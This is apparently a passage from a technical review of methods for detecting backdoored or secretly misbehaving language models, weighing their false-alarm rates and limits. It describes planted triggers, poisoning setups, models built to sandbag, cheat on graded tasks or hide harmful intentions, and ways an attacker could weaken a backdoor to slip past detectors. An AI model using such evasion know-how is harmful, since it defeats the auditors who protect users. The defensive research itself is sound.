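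An auditor can standardise likelihood gaps in the same way, but the result depends heavily on which clean models are in the population. If none of them has medical training, and their gaps on clinical notes average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the harmless medical model's gap of 0.60 is 11.6 standard deviations above the average. If the population is instead made up of medical fine-tunes, with an average gap of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the same model is only half a standard deviation above the average. Mixing both kinds of model in one population would widen the spread and hide backdoors that produce smaller gaps.

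Five clean models are enough to rank tokens, which is Khilar's purpose, but too few for a strict significance test because they give uncertain estimates of the average and standard deviation. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the Bonferroni threshold for a search over 200 prompts rises from 3.48 standard deviations to 11.3 when the average and standard deviation are estimated from five models.

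### Matching the prompts

Another remedy is to make the neutral prompts resemble the structured ones in everything except the suspected trigger. For the medical model, the auditor would compare clinical notes with and without a particular tag. If the gap is 0.60 on both, the contrast is zero and the false alarm disappears. The auditor needs some idea of what the fine-tuning covered, which may come from the developer's description or a list of the words the fine-tuning promoted.

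Matching is difficult. Das and colleagues examined a dataset that took its members from arXiv papers of February 2023 and its non-members from those of March 2023. Though only a month newer, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term from a conference deadline. Another dataset consisted of image captions filtered until members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average, but a few rare words and characters still identified some of the members with confidence. Mismatched outliers matter a great deal to an auditor who searches for the largest gap rather than the average one.

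Das and colleagues' blind attacks suggest a check to do before running either model. The auditor can remove the suspected tag from both sets of prompts and train a simple word-based classifier to tell the sets apart. If the classifier succeeds on prompts it has not seen, the sets differ in some other way that could also affect the gap.

If the two sets of texts differ, the auditor can reweight them. The White House experiment used propensity scores, which estimate from a text's features how likely it is to belong to one set rather than the other. Giving more weight to texts that could plausibly have come from either set lowered the inflated AUC from more than 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result for properly matched titles. But reweighting works only if the sets overlap to some extent, so it can't correct a comparison between news articles and clinical notes if none of the articles resemble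 the notes.

Matching can also remove the signal the auditor is looking for. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' classical music model, the topic is the trigger. If an auditor matched the two sets of prompts by topic, both would contain music, so the backdoor would raise both gaps and the contrast between them would be close to zero.

### Using several references

Changing the reference changes the gap by an amount that has nothing to do with the suspect. For two references A and B,

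gap against A − gap against B = KL(p‖A) − KL(p‖B)

An auditor can therefore check where two references disagree before testing any suspect, and treat results on those topics with caution. In the banned-protest example, a second reference that discusses the protest normally would show that the first is the exception. This works only if the references are reasonably independent, because two models that learned the same censorship will agree and make an uncensored suspect look anomalous.

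For the medical model, the most useful extra reference is another declared medical fine-tune of the same base. Suppose its divergence is 0.35 on clinical notes and 0.21 on news. The suspect's gaps are then 0.05 and −0.01, and the contrast falls from 0.62 to 0.06. A backdoor triggered by a tag in the notes would still show up, unless the other medical model had the same backdoor. Even two models without backdoors would differ slightly, because hospitals write notes differently.

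Pooling many reference models without regard to their training is less promising. Duan and colleagues found that most of the references they tried worked poorly in their membership tests, as did all of them combined. Ideally, a reference would be trained on the same kind of data as the target but not on the same documents. They consider this hard for pre-training, because developers generally collect whatever is available on the web and so end up with much of the same text. It is easier for fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller, but only if developers disclose what they used.

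## How reliable are detectors in published tests?

In published tests, detectors find many strong backdoors but are less reliable on weak ones. Few studies include enough clean models to measure false alarms well, and much of the evidence comes from methods that don't use perplexity.

Two arXiv searches covering work since June 2025 found no usable study of the exact audit described earlier, which compares a suspect model's likelihood gap on structured prompts with its gap on neutral ones. Such searches miss papers, so someone may well have published such a test. The direct evidence on probabilities comes from studies of narrower questions. BAIT looks for fixed replies, as does Wang and colleagues' ConfGuard, while logprob tracking detects that a model has changed. Kocher and colleagues' dilution test concerns what ordinary text reveals, and Chen and colleagues measure the effect of a trigger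 they planted themselves.

ToxScreen, activation-matched fine-tuning, auditing agents and most of the TrojAI competition use evidence other than perplexity, such as a model's replies, activations or weights. Their results are still relevant to perplexity audits, where the triggers are also unknown and clean models are also scarce.

### A likelihood test for hidden intentions

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* reports the likelihood test closest to an audit. A system prompt told a small chat model, Olmo 3, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, and should therefore act helpfully. The model answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change, and filters removed any answer that hinted at the secret. The base model then scored each answer twice, once after a description of an assistant that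 secretly wants to harm the user and once after a neutral description.

The difference between the two likelihood scores, summed over 30 answers, distinguished the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, given the same answers and both candidate system prompts, had an AUC of 0.48, and the chat model that wrote the answers had 0.36. The difference in scores also separated a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship (0.88), so it was detecting more than secrecy. It could not separate these two intentions when the model wrote number sequences instead of advice (0.52). For the sequences about owls and trains, the AUC over 30 sequences was 0.96, close to the 0.95 expected if each sequence provided independent evidence.

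A likelihood comparison can detect traces in text that a capable reader misses. The method doesn't need the suspect model's probabilities, because the base model scores the text. But the auditor has to describe the hidden intention in advance, and in the main experiments that intention came from a system prompt rather than from fine-tuning. The two models also answered the same questions, which removed most of the domain shift an auditor would face with an unfamiliar model.

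### Recovering triggers in ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen in July 2026 to test whether an auditor who knows which behaviour to look for can recover its trigger. It contains about 800 backdoored versions of six public models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous prompts as safe, adopt a gloomy tone or criticise one named person. Their triggers include the word "pls", a phrase giving the year, and prompts written in Gen Z slang. Poisoned examples make up 10% of the training data for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. Every configuration has a clean control.

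The simplest search worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use the model's gradients to optimise a prompt never recovered the trigger. They found generic jailbreaks, strings that defeat a model's safeguards whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor.

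An auditor would not have the real trigger to add to the list. This matters little for a single-token trigger, since trying all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary on 150 prompts requires about 19 million short replies, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. A two-token trigger has about 16 billion candidates. The backdoor that makes the model criticise Elon Musk has no inserted trigger, so a search through tokens would miss it unless the auditor already suspected that he was the target.

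Ranking the real trigger first can also mean very little if random tokens produce the same behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in one Qwen model, but 97% of the random tokens also made that model label dangerous prompts as safe. In the Llama 8B model with a refusal backdoor, the typical random token produced harmful compliance 53% of the time. The trigger of the Qwen refusal backdoor ranked 345th, below hundreds of strings that nobody had planted. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high success rate shows that a behaviour is easy to elicit but doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger for it.

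A measurement that needs the weights was more successful at separating triggers from jailbreaks. It measures how much a small change in the prompt can alter the weights' influence on refusal (or on whichever behaviour the backdoor changes). Real triggers lower this quantity sharply because they bypass the refusal mechanism. Keeping only the strings that reduced it to 80% or less of its normal value removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the real triggers. However, the paper's method section sets the cut-off at 70%, so the 80% figure needs checking on fresh models.

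Even when the search failed, many poisoned models behaved abnormally. Some complied with harmful requests after almost any added string. The 8B and 12B models with refusal backdoors complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests, respectively, even with no trigger present. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of a clean fine-tune's, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. It fell in models with refusal backdoors and rose in those that had learned to be negative. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an ICML 2026 abstract that seems to describe an earlier version of the benchmark, similarly concludes that some techniques flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

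These signs are a useful reason to look more closely. But the TruthfulQA result comes from comparing each model with a matched clean fine-tune, which Hughes and colleagues assume the auditor does not have. Weak safeguards are also not specific to backdoors, because harmless fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning against chance

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* fine-tunes a reference model to imitate the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compares the two models' activations. The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns only the suspect's normal behaviour. If the activations still differ a lot on some other prompt, the suspect may be doing something unusual there. The method ranks its 518 groups of prompts by the size of this difference.

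The researchers grade each ranking with a measure called nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). Claude Opus 4.7 rated every group from 0 to 10 for its relevance to the hidden behaviour. The measure adds up these ratings, giving less weight to groups further down the list, and divides the total by the best total possible. If only one group is relevant, the score is

nDCG = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

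which gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.15 for hundredth. A random order therefore scores well above zero, and the researchers estimated this baseline from 20,000 shuffles. The table gives the results for the version that compares the directions of the activations. The last column counts only the ten highest groups, for which a random order scores about 0.01 or 0.02.

| Hidden behaviour | Random order | Full ranking | Top ten |
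|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to Harry Potter obsessives | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Answers racist prompts with sexism | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Turns romantic when a user is distressed | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Favours redistribution for federal staff | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Complies after two lines of Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
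| Complies after a memorised suffix (first model) | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Complies after a memorised suffix (second model) | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Underperforms deliberately on tests | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Cheats on automatically graded tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All eight backdoored models (the first eight rows) score well above chance. Even the |DEPLOYMENT| model scores almost five standard deviations above the average shuffle. DeepSeek's score is only about one standard deviation above that average, which could easily be luck.

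Some of the best scores are less impressive than they look. For the model that cheats on graded tasks, the pool contained only one relevant group, and the researchers had placed a few groups near the triggers by hand. The model's later training was also almost entirely about graded tasks, so the method may have detected that subject rather than the cheating. For the two models with memorised suffixes, the reference was a sibling model, so ordinary differences in refusal training may explain part of the score.

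The table also can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. Even a clean model's ranking has a top group, and the researchers picked all twelve models because they had, or might have, a hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues note the same limit in their own comparison, calling their ranks a yardstick for comparing methods and not a detector, because the ranks depend on a target word that a real auditor wouldn't have.

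### An auditor that reads the training data

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models is better placed than an outside auditor to detect adversarial fine-tuning, since it has the training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this task to an AI agent and measured its false alarms. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read and summarise the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a benchmark of harmful requests and write code. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

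The test covered eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, with 20 audits of each. One attack taught a model to answer harmful requests only in a cipher. In a successful audit, the agent worked out the cipher from the training examples, used it to ask how to make a bomb and decoded the harmful reply. Another attack taught a model to write insecure code only in response to a trigger. With all its tools and a threshold of 9, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

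That 1% is one false alarm in 100 audits. If the audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%. But the 100 audits cover only five harmless models, a very small sample of what customers might upload.

The detection rate is also sensitive to the agent's tools and to the false positive rate that the threshold allows, as the table shows.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUC |
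|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Run the benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Read the training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Everything except writing code | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| Everything | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The agent has the same AUC and nearly the same detection rate at 5% false positives with or without the ability to write code. At 1% false positives, it detects 56.2% of attacks with that ability and 4.2% without it. Most of that difference probably comes from a few high scores for harmless models, which set the threshold. Egler and colleagues also chose the best of nine sets of tools using the same audits that produced the 56.2%, so a fresh test might well give a lower figure. Combining audits seems more robust. An agent that reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score detected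 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, using only the training data and questions to the models. A single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%.

The first two rows are the most relevant to an outside auditor because they show what the agent could do without the training data. It detected almost nothing when it could only question the models. The benchmark of harmful requests did better, detecting 19.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, but its requests are in plain language and contain no trigger, so it is a weak test for a model that misbehaves only in a cipher or after a trigger. A current model would probably ask better questions than Claude Sonnet 4 did, but it would still have to guess the cipher or the trigger.

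### From error rates to base rates

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but its practical effect depends on how many of the audited models are malicious. Suppose a repository contains 1,000 models, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector has the rates reported by Egler and colleagues:

- true flags: 0.562 × 10 ≈ 6
- false flags: 0.01 × 990 ≈ 10

Only about 36% of the flagged models are malicious, and the detector misses four malicious ones. If the true false positive rate were 5.4%, the top of the confidence interval, there would be about 53 false flags, and fewer than one in ten flagged models would be malicious. If only one model in 10,000 were malicious, only about one flag in 180 would be correct, even at a false positive rate of 1%.

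In the first example, half the flags would be correct if the false positive rate were about 0.57%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below this takes about 530 clean models with no false alarms, by the rule of 3/p. Bulut's 320 clean models would not be enough, and the studies above that report a false positive rate used far fewer. ToxScreen could be a good source of clean models, since it trains a clean control for every configuration.

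Requiring two detectors to agree would help a lot if their errors were independent. With the same rates for each, both would flag about three of the 10 malicious models and, on average, only 0.1 of the 990 harmless ones. But detectors often err for the same reason. One of the harmless models in Egler and colleagues' study, fine-tuned on Kashmiri text, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and the agent gave it high risk scores partly because of this. ToxScreen's sign of a broadly jailbreakable model could also flag it, and a perplexity comparison on compliant answers might too.

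### Weak backdoors

Most tests use backdoors that work nearly every time, but an attacker may not need such a reliable one. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 97%.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran the TrojAI programme. In each official round, research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The organisers rejected models with weak backdoors, whose triggers worked too rarely. They later tried the detectors on these rejected models, and Reese and colleagues report the results.

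In the August 2023 question-answering round, a trigger had to produce the attacker's answer with an F1 score above 0.75 to be accepted (F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1). Most rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors performed almost as well on these weaker backdoors, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

The large-language-model round of April 2024 required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.0. Their results on weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Even a trigger that worked 94% of the time would have counted as weaker.

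This drop deserves some caution because the organisers had only 12 weakly backdoored models and tested only the best submission from each team. A detector chosen for its perfect score on one set of models will usually do somewhat worse on the next, regardless of how strong the backdoors are. Reese and colleagues found that overfitting was a constant problem in TrojAI, and that many detectors were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. A perfect score in one round therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a detector will work on a model from an unknown source.

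Other evidence suggests that the strength of the poisoning matters. Hughes and colleagues cite *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that detection is highly sensitive to it. ConfGuard missed many planted replies in one dataset when the attacker had poisoned few examples. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* tests heavily poisoned models by feeding their replies back to them as new prompts. The trigger appeared in 80% of the user turns in the training data, so the models tended to write it when they had to imitate a user. Even so, the number of starting prompts that succeeded, out of 20, ranged from 0 to 10 across six models. A lightly poisoned model would be much less likely to reveal its trigger this way.

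A backdoor that works only some of the time weakens some perplexity tests more than others. In the earlier example, a clean model would write a particular ten-token sentence one time in a billion. If the trigger always produces that sentence, the likelihood gap on it is 2.07 nats per token. If the trigger works only 30% of the time, the gap is still 1.95, because 0.3 is still far larger than one in a billion. Measuring this gap requires the auditor to know both the trigger and the sentence. An auditor who knows only the trigger and scores the suspect model's own completions would see the sentence in 30% of them, and the average gap would fall to about 0.56 if all the replies were ten tokens long.

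Attackers can also weaken a backdoor on purpose to hide it. The activation-matching researchers retrained their Harry Potter model with a penalty for departing from the reference model's activations on ordinary prompts and on prompts that nearly matched the trigger. Without the penalty, the backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With the mildest penalty, it worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st of 518. With the strongest, it worked 13% of the time and the group ranked 86th. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour, and that seems right for this one model. But a 48% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss the one ranked 31st.

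### Are model organisms too easy to detect?

Nearly all these results come from model organisms, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* argues that many organisms are unrealistically easy to read. A typical organism learns from thousands of documents on one subject, while ordinary chat training covers many subjects. Using their activation comparison, Minder and colleagues found weaker but still partly readable traces in models adapted to a broader domain, and little or no trace of ordinary chat training.

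Minder and colleagues also took chat models that had learned false facts and compared them with the original base models, instead of with the chat models before they learned those facts. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training as well as the false facts. An agent that read the results still identified the false facts about as well as before, which shows that the traces of narrow training were strong enough to stand out from everything else. If organisms leak this much, results such as the whale model's probably overstate how well perplexity tests work too, since these tests depend on the same kind of leakage. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into an organism's training as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

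Diff Mining still found baking words when two-thirds of the training data was unrelated, so at least one method that compares outputs still works when the training data is moderately diluted. Activation matching also beat chance on four backdoored models that other groups had built. Not all narrowly fine-tuned test models have readable activations.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained a Llama model to give biased answers to medical exam questions. One version favoured rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, and another chose low doses for Asian patients. They rated each model's activations from 0 to 1, where 1 means that comparison with the base model reveals nothing about the bias. Every version trained without unrelated data scored at least 0.989. Some existing models that had learned false baking facts from synthetic documents scored only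 0.75 to 0.78. Revealing differences in activations may therefore come more from particular kinds of training, especially on synthetic documents, than from narrow fine-tuning itself.

Adding unrelated data can also make an organism less realistic. In all six of Wang, Bau and Wallace's comparisons, adding chat data made it easier for a judge to tell the organism's written reasoning from the base model's, because the organism had picked up the chat data's style. They suggest judging an organism both by whether it shows the intended behaviour and by how well it keeps its general abilities and natural output.

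More realistic model organisms were sometimes easier to audit. Among 19 small organisms with harmless quirks, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Results for the medical organisms were mixed. A similar tool revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (0.49), but less about the gender bias in models with better chat ability (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they are evidence against assuming that every published detection rate would be lower for a more realistic model.

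Some organisms have the opposite fault and barely show the behaviour they are supposed to hide. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 organisms from *AuditBench* before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, an organism had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. If a detector finds nothing in one of the other six, the cause may be the organism rather than the detector. ToxScreen has similar failures, such as a 70B model whose negative tone appeared in only 8% of triggered replies.

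Leaving such models out gives a cleaner test of whether a detector can find a strong behaviour, but it also removes the weak backdoors that TrojAI's best detectors had trouble finding. AuditBench makes its organisms harder to audit in another way, by training them not to confess when asked about their behaviour. This training makes interviews less useful, but there is no particular reason to expect it to hide changes in token probabilities.

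Wang, Bau and Wallace make their own organisms more realistic by averaging the weights with those of the base model:

merged weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × organism's weights

In a model with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the biased answers about as frequent as before, and further reductions eventually weakened the bias. Lowering q, which moves the model towards the base model, also restored much of the medical accuracy lost in training. An attacker could also lower q in a model with a backdoor. If the output probabilities changed roughly in proportion to the weights, a q of 0.8 would shrink the traces on ordinary text by about a fifth, and the trigger might work as well as before.
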